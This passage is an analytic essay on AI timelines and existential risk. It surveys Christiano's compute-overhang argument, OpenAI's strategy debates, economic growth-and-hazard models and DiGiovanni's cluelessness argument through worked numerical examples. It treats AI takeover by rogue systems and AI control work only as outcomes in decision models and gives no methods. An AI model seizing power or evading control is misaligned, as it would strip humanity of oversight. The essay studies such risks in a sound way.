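Christiano would much prefer transformative AI to arrive in a world where training it costs $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since there would be less room for a sudden jump. If nobody spent more than $10 million on training a model until 2030, while chips got cheaper and investors had plenty of money, spending could jump to $10 billion within a year or two of somebody showing what a large model can do. AI would then improve enormously before anyone had studied the models in between. If spending had instead been rising all along and had already reached $10 billion, the next tenfold increase would take $100 billion, along with new factories and power stations, which take years to build.

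Methods and mistaken beliefs can also create an overhang. If AI had stayed awkward to use, people would have kept underestimating it and then reacted all at once. Christiano thought it was especially bad for progress to be slow because no one had thought of RLHF, since someone can fix that in months, whereas a shortage of chip factories takes much longer to fix.

To show how the trade might work, he supposed that work today makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would, but brings the point when AI becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic only half a year closer. The second shift is smaller because investment, chips and the training of new researchers all speed up a little but still take time.

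| | Without the extra work | With the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a given level | January 2024 | January 2023 |
| AI reaches the end point | January 2034 | July 2033 |
| Time between them | 10 years | 10.5 years |

In this example, which uses invented dates, people lose a year with the weaker systems and gain half a year with the stronger ones. If a year of preparation is worth twice as much in the later period, the gain and the loss are equal. More generally, if people get back a share *s* of each year they lose, and later time is worth *r* times as much as earlier time, the trade is worth making only when *s* × *r* is greater than 1. That means *r* must be more than 2 when *s* is a half, and more than 10 when *s* is a tenth.

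Christiano thought time would be worth much more later, because researchers can study deception better in a model capable of it and governments tend to act once a danger is visible. He judged most of the safety community's work in early 2023 to be at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe. He thought faster progress had been good on balance until about the time of GPT-3 and had probably been bad since, though less bad than people who ignore the overhang suppose. Conjecture broadly agreed in the discussion of its post, but put the turning point at GPT-2, in 2019. By Christiano's account, he did most of his RLHF research while faster progress was still good on balance, but ChatGPT launched after it had probably become harmful. He said he might change his mind if serious safety work turned out to start only with later models.

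A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, questioned whether any of the lost time is regained. In a small set of past advances in AI and other technologies, a large jump didn't seem to slow later progress. If that holds for AI, *s* is close to zero and bringing AI forward loses almost the full year. The researcher stressed that the work was very preliminary and used no rigorous statistics.

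Conjecture objected that using up an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities, and that any discovery could be the one that makes AI dangerous. The first point is true, but Christiano had already counted the discovery as a downside. The second is more serious because his calculation depends on people surviving the extra progress and getting to use the time gained later, and nobody could say in advance which capabilities were safe to add to which model.

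The engineer could use the same calculation for Speed. If she thinks *s* could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7 and *r* anything from 1 to 10, *s* × *r* could be anything from 0.1 to 7. Some of the probability functions in her representor will imply that bringing AI forward gains valuable time, and others will imply that it wastes it.

### Altman's version

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the overhang part of the company's public strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people could get used to them gradually. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he sorted the possibilities by how soon AGI arrives and how fast it then leads to much more powerful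 systems, a phase known as takeoff. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They expected an early AGI to leave less of an overhang of computing power and to make it easier for developers to coordinate.

Commenters there disagreed about what a compute overhang is. One took it to mean the extra computing power that developers could buy today if they tried. An early AGI leaves a large overhang by that definition, because nobody has yet spent as much as they could. Another thought Altman meant the effect of waiting. After ten more years of progress in chips, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, so anyone could build it and many copies could run at once. Building AGI early would then mean a smaller overhang. Altman's conclusion follows only if the second definition is used and the first kind of overhang is small.

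Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, pointed out that gradual change doesn't require speed. A company that wanted society to adapt could release one model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it, then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft with Bing in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He guessed at the fuller argument behind the strategy and identified three conditions for it to work.

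1. Giving up time now really does gain time later.
2. A little time later is worth a lot of time now.
3. Everyone involved then uses the later time well.

The first two conditions are the *s* and *r* of Christiano's sum. Alexander doubted all three. A company can gain time by building a lead only if it keeps the lead, but Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. The safety researchers he talked to were already fully occupied with existing models, and one told him that the case for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. The third condition requires companies that are racing now to become cautious when the stakes and the profits are highest.

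*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) is an attempt by two outsiders to make the best case for OpenAI's view, though neither was fully convinced by it. They concede that a slow takeoff would be even safer if AGI came much later. But they think a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, because there were only a few leading labs in 2023, all of them Western, and most took the risks seriously. Later there might be more labs, in more countries, with less interest in safety. They list several things that could overturn the argument, including how hard alignment is and whether people can slow AI down without building up an overhang.

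A commenter on the post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because companies can only choose whether to speed up, and takeoff depends mostly on the technology. The commenter then imagined two equally likely worlds.

| Chance that humanity survives | Companies speed up | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very hard and takeoff is fast | 0% | 1% |
| Alignment is tricky and overhangs matter | 50% | 5% |
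| Average | 25% | 3% |

With these numbers, speeding up is far better, and it stays better unless the first world is at least about 98 percent likely. But nearly all of the advantage comes from assuming that speed raises the chance of survival in the second world from 5 to 50 percent, which is what people disagree about. If speed instead lowered that chance from 50 to 45 percent, companies should hold back however likely each world is.

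### More chips

A year after Altman's essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, argued that this contradicted the essay. He reasoned that the takeoff would be slower if computing power were scarce when AGI arrived. More chips would bring AGI sooner and make the takeoff faster, without helping anyone understand the systems better.

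A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay separated three sources of faster progress: cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms, and considered the first more or less inevitable. If it is, holding back the other two lets unused hardware build up, while buying chips as they appear uses up that overhang. This is a fair defence of spending heavily on existing chips, but not of paying for new chip factories, because it rests on the assumption that AI companies don't influence the supply of chips.

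The $7 trillion never materialised, but in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The plan fits the overhang argument better than chip factories do, because data centres use chips. But orders of that size also give manufacturers a reason to expand, and the 2023 argument warned against more supply. OpenAI could defend the build-up in other ways, such as by pointing to the benefits of AI or to rivals who would build the data centres anyway. Lovely acknowledged that Altman might have changed his mind about overhangs, and asked to hear about it if he had.

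### The evidence since 2023

By the middle of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using RLHF in their main chat models. This supports both Habryka's view that RLHF was commercially important and Christiano's view that companies would adopt it quickly once they needed it. But it can't show how quickly they would have invented RLHF.

The market for chips gives mixed evidence about the overhang. Computing power ran short in 2023, and Lovely quotes Elon Musk saying that AI processors were harder to get than drugs. The shortage suggests that the boom had used up much of the available hardware, as Christiano's argument predicts. But the boom also made Nvidia, the main supplier, worth more than $1 trillion, which gave chip makers the money and the motive to produce more. In a later LessWrong exchange, one participant asked how the overhang argument could account for this. The other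 accepted that the boom had advanced AI chips, but still expected earlier language models to mean a slower takeoff. Neither had a model that could settle the disagreement. If the boom sped up chip production enough, *s* could be negative, and making AI look a year more advanced would bring the end point more than a year closer.

AI's growing role in research also affects both sides. AI agents now do so much of the work at companies such as Anthropic that a later month contains far more research than a month did in 2018, which raises *r* if much of that research goes into safety. But the same agents also find better algorithms, so the supply of people or chips may no longer limit progress, and the extra half year may never come.

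The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks Christiano only partly confronted the consequences of his work. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, he thinks newspapers would still be mentioning AI only briefly on page 19. He compares practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so reliable control is part of what makes a nuclear arsenal possible. Nielsen doesn't conclude that people should stop such work, because it may also be the only route to safe systems. In a 2025 talk, *ASI existential risk*, he argued that the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escapes their control. On that view, alignment work can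 achieve its aims and still increase the danger, so better evidence about how RLHF affected the speed of AI progress would settle only part of the question.

Some of the missing facts can never be known. OpenAI's records might show how much RLHF improved ChatGPT, and investors might say why they invested. But no record shows when another lab would have released a popular chatbot if OpenAI hadn't, or what Google would have done in the meantime. Conjecture suggested that without GPT-2 and GPT-3 the field might not have settled on large language models, and might have built smaller, more specialised systems instead. Christiano thought the technology would have followed much the same path whoever was working on it. His half year can't be measured either, because even if AI becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic, people will see only the date when it does, not the date when it otherwise would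 have.

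## 2020 to 2024: models in which faster progress raises or lowers risk

Christiano's calculation compared preparation time now with preparation time later. It left out the risk that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic kills people while they prepare for advanced AI, and slower progress exposes them to that risk for longer. Between 2020 and 2024, economists and philosophers included this risk in formal models. Some found that faster progress makes humanity safer and others that it may not, depending on their assumptions about where the risk comes from.

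### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a transition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk, since an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects it. AI is perhaps the clearest step risk. People have a reason to leave a risky state quickly, but whether to hurry or delay a risky transition depends on whether they would be better prepared later.

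Advanced AI involves both kinds of risk if it could protect people from other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year until AI arrives and ends them, and its arrival carries a 10 percent risk.

- If AI arrives in ten years, the chance of survival is 0.999¹⁰ × 0.9 = 89.10 percent.
- If it arrives in nine years and is no more dangerous, the chance is 0.999⁹ × 0.9 = 89.19 percent.
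- If it arrives in nine years and the lost year of preparation raises its risk to 10.5 percent, the chance is 0.999⁹ × 0.895 = 88.70 percent.

If advanced AI arrives a year sooner, it avoids about 0.1 percentage points of other risk, so total risk rises if losing that year adds more than 0.1 points to the risk from AI. If the AI risk is 10 percent, a year of preparation is worth the wait as long as it removes about one hundredth of that risk. If the AI risk is only 1 percent, the year has to remove about a tenth of it.

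According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, delaying AI tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other existential risks, and tends to increase it otherwise. This is right only if people use the delay to make AI safer. A 50 percent risk from AI is no reason to wait if nobody can reduce it, although a large risk leaves more room for improvement.

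The figure of 0.1 percent is doubtful too. One estimate, based on the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, puts the risk of human extinction from natural disasters below one in 870,000 a year. So nearly all of the 0.1 percent would have to come from human technology, and AI might not remove that danger. It could help people make new diseases as well as detect them. If AI ended only half of the other risks, its arrival a year sooner would avert only half as much risk.

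### Why richer societies might buy more safety

In these sums, the yearly risk stays the same until AI arrives. Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, asked how economic growth changes it. In a 2019 draft that became a working paper in 2020, he wrote the hazard rate, the risk of existential catastrophe per year, as

hazard = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is total consumption, H is total safety goods (from laboratory protection to arms treaties), and δ is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly safety lowers it. Suppose ε is 0.5 and β is 0.3. If consumption and safety both double, the hazard rises by 15 percent, because 2^(0.5 − 0.3) is about 1.15. If consumption doubles while safety quadruples, the hazard falls by about 7 percent.

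When ε is larger than β, growth makes the world more dangerous unless safety grows faster than consumption. Aschenbrenner argued that safety eventually would, because people value extra consumption less as they get richer but still have their lives to lose. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose γ is 1.5 and consumption is measured in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living. A society at level 4 would then accept up to a 23 percent chance of destruction in return for permanently doubling its consumption, while a society at level 64 would accept at most 4 percent. The richer society accepts less risk because it has a more comfortable life to protect, even if it cares no more about its distant descendants.

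Risk follows an inverted U, which economists call a Kuznets curve. It rises while people are rich enough to build dangerous things but too poor to give up much for safety, then falls as they grow richer. Growth during the rise increases the danger at first but improves the chance of surviving in the long run. This happens only if ε isn't too far above β. If the gap is large and research quickly runs into diminishing returns, catastrophe may be unavoidable however fast the economy grows.

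Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubted that consumption drives the worst risks. New technology seems a likelier cause. An engineered virus, for example, is dangerous because someone knows how to make it, regardless of how much people consume.

### Cutting years out of a dangerous period

In December 2024 Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell released a new version in which the hazard depends on the level of technology. Their first argument uses no economics. If X is the area under the curve of the hazard over time, the chance of surviving forever, leaving natural disasters aside, is e^(−X). Surviving forever is therefore possible only if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually.

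Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages of technology, each lasting 20 years, before it is safe. The yearly hazard is 0.1 percent in the first stage, 0.5 percent in the second and 0.1 percent in the third. X is then 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.14, and the chance of survival is 87 percent. If technology moves twice as fast, each stage lasts ten years, X is 0.07, and the chance of survival is 93 percent. The speed-up helps in this model because humanity has to go through the dangerous second stage anyway and now spends less time there. People living in the first stage might still reasonably think the speed-up was a mistake, because it brings the second stage closer.

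Stopping forever in the first stage looks safe only for a while, because X grows by 0.001 a year without end and passes 0.14 after 140 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs that followed.

A temporary pause is different because people can use it to make later stages safer. A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that if risk is low now but will peak later, rushing through the peak may not be best, and that people worried about extinction mostly want to lower the peak by spending more on safety. In the three-stage example, each year of pausing in the first stage adds 0.001 to X. If people use the pause to cut the second stage's hazard from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, X falls by 0.02, so a pause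 of up to 20 years would be worthwhile. The basic model can't show this benefit because its hazard depends only on technology, so pausing can't make later stages safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who decides how much to give up for safety:

hazard = δ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume. The planner chooses x, the share of A that people consume, and gives up the rest through safety spending or bans on risky production. The exponent α measures how much technology raises the hazard, and β measures how much restraint lowers it. They assume β is greater than α, so a society that puts all its new capacity into safety can reduce the risk without becoming poorer.

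Even an impatient planner eventually lowers the hazard after letting it rise at first. Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ. If γ is above 1, X is finite, so humanity has a chance of surviving, and any lasting jump forward in technology improves that chance. If γ is 1 or below, the planner never becomes careful enough, and catastrophe is certain eventually. When γ is below 1, faster growth can also make the expected date of catastrophe earlier. Studies of how people work and save generally support a γ between 1 and 2.

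In their simulation, the two economists set γ at 1.5, technology growth at 2 percent a year and the current hazard at 0.1 percent, a figure often quoted from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now. In the very long run, consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year, because people give up an ever larger share of what they could consume. The chance of survival from today is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose several inputs to make the graph clear, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

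### When the speed itself is dangerous

If AI is mainly a step risk, the hazard should depend on both the level of technology and how fast it is changing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the risk in each year by 2^ζ but halves the number of years spent on any stretch of technology. If policy doesn't change, the total risk on that stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1).

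- If ζ is 0.5, total risk falls by 29 percent.
- If ζ is 1, it stays the same. Each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, an image from the economist Charles Jones, and pulling faster doesn't change the odds.
- If ζ is 2, it doubles.

With an ideal planner, the turning point is higher. Once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety that year, and one safety measure can cover several experiments. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, costs the same however many laboratories are busy, although each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates this saving, and present the exercise only as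 evidence that policy can change the answer.

### Assumptions that AI may break

The main result is about technology as a whole, but the engineer would be speeding up only one part of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, so that the hazard in year t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero. Frontier AI is closer to this second case than to a general advance in technology. A better training method doesn't make legislatures work faster, and although stronger models may help safety researchers, nobody knows whether they help enough for safety to keep up.

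The model also has a single planner who looks after all of humanity. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, one participant objected that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and will keep doing so no matter how rich they get. AI companies have a milder version of this problem. An executive who would gladly give up some revenue for safety may still refuse if a less careful rival would then take the lead.

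The planner can also change policy immediately. This hardly matters in the simulation, because the danger builds up over decades. If AI made the economy grow very quickly, people could become rich enough to want strict safety rules only a short time before they needed them, and parliaments and regulators might not be ready.

The model also assumes that if β is greater than α, a society can always reduce the hazard by spending enough on safety. This is plausible for disease monitoring but less clear for an AI more capable than its makers. A society could spend half its income on the control problem and still not solve it, especially if the research has to proceed in a fixed order and needs time more than money.

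Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could reverse their result, but think it would have to be bad enough, for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments currently do far less about existential risk than even an impatient planner would. They also warn against using their paper to oppose regulation, because in their model growth helps largely by bringing about strict regulation sooner.

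### Ord's moving end date

In his essay for Forethought, Ord treats survival as only part of what matters. He argues that bringing all progress forward by a year is a gain if humanity's end date stays fixed and life improves in the meantime, and a loss if the end comes earlier too. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under it is the total value of the future. The change in the total depends only on the present value, the final value and the length of the advance, not on the shape of the curve in between.

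Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left, and a year is worth 1 unit now, 10 at the end and 6 on average. The future is then worth 6,000 units. Advancing everything by one year could have any of these effects.

| What happens to humanity's end | Change in total value |
|---|---|
| It stays on the same date | 10 − 1 = +9 |
| It comes a year sooner | −1 |
| It comes a year sooner, but people skip a year with a 0.1% risk of extinction | 6 − 1 = +5 |
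| The same, but less preparation adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk from AI | 6 − 12 − 1 = −7 |

If we consider only the first two cases, the advance is good on average if the chance of a fixed end date is more than 10 percent. A person who expects the future to be much better than the present could therefore favour progress even if she thinks humanity will probably destroy itself.

The second row is a pure step risk, like Jones's roulette, in which the odds stay the same and humanity loses a year. The third row follows a qualification Ord makes. An advance that skips a year may also let people avoid that year's danger, which can make the advance good again even when the rest of the danger arrives early. The danger avoided is the state risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe. The fourth row combines Ord's arithmetic with the earlier example about preparation, and is the closest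 of the four to the engineer's problem.

A longer future makes changes in risk much more important, but it doesn't change the value of the one-year advance itself. If humanity had a million years left at the same average value, the first two rows would still be +9 and −1, but avoiding a 0.1 percent risk would add 6,000 units and raising risk by 0.2 percentage points would subtract 12,000. This is why Ord, like Bostrom in 2003, thinks an advance is rarely as valuable as reducing existential risk.

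Ord also considers permanent speed-ups, which make every later stage arrive proportionally sooner. With the 1,000-year figures, a 1 percent speed-up gains about 40 units if the end date is fixed and loses about 59 if it moves. But he suspects that most apparent speed-ups are only advances. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only brought it forward. The same is probably true of a training method that several AI labs are close to finding. Some advances are also temporary. Faster AI could bring humanity sooner to a plateau it would have reached anyway, after which events return to their old schedule. In that case the end date doesn't move, and the advance is good as long as life on the plateau is better than life now and going faster doesn't make people less likely to get there.

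### The safest speed

In a new version of their growth paper, dated December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine which rate of technological growth gives the lowest total risk. They conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. According to a passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), a blog post about the paper, the safest rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. But it is never zero as long as there is any state risk.

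A simplified example shows how the two kinds of risk determine the safest speed. Suppose a stretch of technological progress takes 50 years at today's speed, and the state risk is 0.1 percent a year. Rapid change adds a yearly risk that quadruples when speed doubles, so ζ is 2 for this part. The table shows the sum of the yearly risks over the whole stretch, for three guesses about the risk from change at today's speed.

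| Speed | Change adds 0.025% a year | Change adds 0.1% a year | Change adds 0.4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 10.6% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Today's | 6.25% | 10% | 25% |
| Twice today's | 5% | 12.5% | 42.5% |

The safest of these speeds is twice today's in the first column, today's in the second and half of today's in the third. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but can't tell which column describes the real world therefore can't say whether progress is too fast or too slow.

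*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) deals with a different choice, whether a society should accept transformative AI at all if it brings fast growth and does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version the risk of extinction rises with consumption. When people's aversion to risk, the same quantity as γ, is well above 1, the planner would essentially never accept the technology. When it is around 1 or below, faster growth makes AI more attractive. A high γ is thus good news about growth for Trammell and Aschenbrenner and a reason to refuse AI here. The two findings are compatible. People who gain little from extra wealth will give up a lot of it for safety, and they will also turn down a dangerous way of getting more. (Bostrom's 2026 timing models, which Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes as a case for "cautious acceleration", also weigh benefits against risk, but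 for people now alive.)

These models support stopping technology forever for the sake of survival only when all the danger comes from new steps and none from the present state. None of the models shows that speeding up AI by itself is safe. That depends mostly on how much yearly risk from other sources advanced AI would remove, and on how much a year of preparation would reduce the risk from AI itself. This last quantity plays the same part as ζ in the growth models.

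Economists can estimate γ from how people save and work, but they have no comparable data for either of these numbers. Humanity has never gone extinct, so they have to estimate the yearly risk from judgments about wars and pandemics that didn't happen, and the share of that risk that AI would remove depends on what people do with it. Nobody can measure the value of preparation either, because humanity will go through the transition only once. Under the engineer's probability function B, losing a year of preparation lowers the chance of survival by far more than 0.1 percentage points, while under A the drop is smaller than that.

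## 2025: the argument from consequences nobody has thought of

The growth models depend on quantities that nobody can measure, such as the value of a year of preparation, but the economists could at least identify them. In June 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni published four linked posts about effects that people have never thought of, or have thought of only in outline. He calls this unawareness, and argues that it is so extensive that someone who wants to do the most good for everyone has no grounds for preferring any act to any other. If he is right, the engineer can't say that Speed or Slow is better or worse for the world than the railway.

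He means "everyone" literally. The impartial altruist he has in mind gives equal weight to every being that can suffer or flourish, including animals, people living a million years from now and perhaps conscious software.

### Three premises

In DiGiovanni's term, you c-prefer A to B if you prefer it because of an impartial comparison of what the two acts might lead to. An engineer who turns down Speed because she promised her father never to work on AI prefers the railway, but she doesn't c-prefer it. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, his June 2026 restatement, DiGiovanni uses three premises to argue that nobody is justified in c-preferring anything.

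Under the normative premise, you are justified in c-preferring A only if you in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. You don't have to know what she would conclude. But if you had exactly as much reason to think she would put the difference at +10 as at −10, and likewise for every other figure, you should expect a difference of zero. The premise also rules out relying on a rule of thumb unless you can explain why following it tends to make the total consequences better. Having to choose something doesn't justify a c-preference either. The engineer must accept one of her offers before they expire, but the deadline is no evidence that the job she picks is better for the world.

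The conceptual premise is that if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no argument for expecting your idealised self to rank A above, below or level with B. This rules out giving each act one exact expected value, as a Bayesian would, and it also rules out always going with a best guess. The second affects many more people, because plenty who would never put a number on Speed would still say it is probably bad on balance.

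The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two acts' total consequences really is that coarse. Without it, someone could accept the other two premises and carry on as before by holding that those premises apply only to a few strange cases.

DiGiovanni says people can still justify eating a sandwich under his argument. They know how food affects the body and have eaten a great many sandwiches without disaster, so they can dismiss the possibility that some unknown mechanism will make this one fatal. Strictly speaking, his conclusion also covers the sandwich's effects on the whole future, but people don't choose lunch for those effects. With faster AI, people do care about effects on the whole future, and they have neither a good understanding of the mechanisms nor a record of success.

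The best evidence against DiGiovanni is that skilled forecasters succeed even with snap judgments. He accepts that intuition can take in more than people can put into words. But the wars and elections that forecasters predict depend on familiar human behaviour, and their estimates of the risk from AI still differ by several orders of magnitude after long debate.

### Why the value becomes a range

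DiGiovanni puts all the outcomes nobody has conceived of into one hypothesis, which he calls the catch-all. The outcomes people have conceived of are also a problem, because they are described so coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous number of outcomes. The AI might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1 percent of the reachable universe.

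A gambler rolling a die knows the six possible outcomes and what each one pays, but someone thinking about an AI takeover has no such list. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), one probability function gives the paperclips a weight of 0.8 and the 1 percent human share a weight of 0.2, and another reverses these weights. If we invent values of 0 for the paperclips and 10 for the human share, a takeover has an expected value of 2 under the first function and 8 under the second. DiGiovanni thinks picking one function would be arbitrary, so he keeps them all, and the expected value becomes a range.

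Speed is worth anything from −6 to +4 under the engineer's functions A and B. It is better than a certain loss of 7 and worse than a certain gain of 5, but she can't rank it against any amount within that range. The range doesn't imply that more thought would uncover a true figure inside it. DiGiovanni therefore needs only a wide range, not a perfect balance of good and bad effects, which would be an incredible coincidence. Ranges don't always prevent comparison. You can know that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing the exact height of either.

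He gives two reasons for expecting the ranges to be very wide when the whole future is at stake.

People don't discover possibilities at random. Those biased towards action may think of reasons why a project would work, while those averse to risk may think of reasons why it would fail. People also think of what interests them and what their friends are discussing. The effects they have missed may therefore be very different from the ones they know, and nobody can say in which direction.

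The other is that dividing the future into finer categories soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether alignment succeeds or whether one company dominates, produce 1,024 categories, and twenty produce more than a million. Even if someone describes a few of these categories, each will still be too vague to assign a value to.

Greaves and her colleague William MacAskill don't think the ranges are wide enough to matter here. They doubt that any reasonable representor contains a probability function under which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how many ways such work could backfire.

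Critics also point out that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. He agrees, but says that some vagueness is unavoidable and that a single number would be more arbitrary. His use of maximality to compare acts weakens this answer, because the result can depend on whether the worst function gives −0.1 or +0.1.

### A model of safety work

DiGiovanni's main example is someone deciding whether to work on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing serious damage even if they try to. The intended effects look good, and the work might inspire other people to join. But it might also speed up AI capabilities, or make companies complacent about misalignment. The people it inspires might have done more good elsewhere. Its largest effect might be on a race between developers that ends in a war with new kinds of weapons. The person therefore has no idea whether the work is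 good or bad. Learning that it might also do a little harm to conscious software would not change that.

He turns this story into a model in which one of four kinds of future soon becomes permanent.

- **Rogue:** AIs that have taken power from humans lock in their own values and settle space.
- **Benevolent:** relatively kind humans lock in theirs and settle space.
- **Malevolent:** relatively cruel humans do so.
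- **Other:** anything else happens, including a catastrophe that keeps everyone on Earth from settling space, and everything nobody has thought of.

Control work changes how likely each of the four futures is, but not how good it would be. The value of the work is the sum of each future's change in probability multiplied by that future's value. The four changes in probability must sum to zero.

| Future | Change in its probability, in percentage points | Its value |
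|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | whatever makes the sum zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

DiGiovanni admits that he made these numbers up, since his complaint is that nobody has anything better. He then picks three pairs of cases from within the ranges. Each cell below shows a change in probability multiplied by a value, and the totals are in hundredths of a unit.

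| Case | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −2 × 0.7 | 1 × 2 | 0.1 × −0.2 | 0.9 × 0 | +0.58 |
| 1b | −2 × 0.7 | 1 × 0.2 | 0.1 × −0.2 | 0.9 × 0 | −1.22 |
| 2a | −0.5 × 0 | 1 × 0.6 | 0.5 × −0.1 | −1 × 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 2b | 0.5 × 0 | 1 × 0.6 | 0.5 × −0.1 | −2 × 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 3a | −0.2 × 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.10 |
| 3b | −0.2 × 0.1 | 0.04 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0.16 × −0.2 | −0.03 |

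Cases 1a and 1b differ only in how good a benevolent future would be. With the other numbers held fixed, control work does good only if that future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as a rogue one. The work lowers the probability of Rogue by two points but raises the probability of Benevolent by only one, and most of the other point goes to futures worth nothing.

In case 2b, control work makes rogue AI more likely, perhaps because companies become complacent. In case 3b, it makes rogue AI less likely, as intended, but most of the lost probability shifts to Other, which might mean a war, and little to Benevolent. DiGiovanni says that an act has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would be good for the world, and implementation robustness if it would change the target that way without doing greater harm elsewhere. Control work lacks outcome robustness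 in the first pair of cases and implementation robustness in the other two pairs.

Even a much more effective project could do more harm than good. Suppose it moves ten percentage points of probability from Rogue to Benevolent and only one from Rogue to Malevolent. If Rogue is worth 0.5, Benevolent 0.55 and Malevolent −0.5, the gain is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and the loss is 1 × 1 = 1.

Someone who is happy to use best guesses won't find the model persuasive. If she takes the midpoint of every range, control work is worth about +0.19 hundredths, so she should go ahead with it. DiGiovanni would reply that the midpoints are no better supported than any other numbers in the ranges. They disagree about the conceptual premise, and adding detail to the model wouldn't settle that disagreement.

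### The same model for a speed-up

The engineer's job at the frontier lab involves the same four futures with the same values, but different changes in probability. Suppose she is sure that Speed makes a rogue future one percentage point more likely, because people have less time to prepare. Half of that point is taken from the probability of Benevolent. The other half is taken from Other, because AI arriving sooner leaves less time for a war to ruin civilisation first. The shifts are invented, but all the values below are within DiGiovanni's ranges.

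| Value of Rogue | Value of Benevolent | Value of Other | Effect of Speed, in hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.75 − 0.25 = −0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.5 − 0 = +0.3 |

A benevolent future is better than a rogue one in both rows, and she is certain that Speed makes a rogue one more likely. She still can't say that Speed is bad, because in the second row the alternative to a rogue future is too often an empty one. If she instead believes that a careful company's lead makes rogue AI less likely, and the shifts are reversed, the signs reverse too and Speed is worth +0.8 or −0.3.

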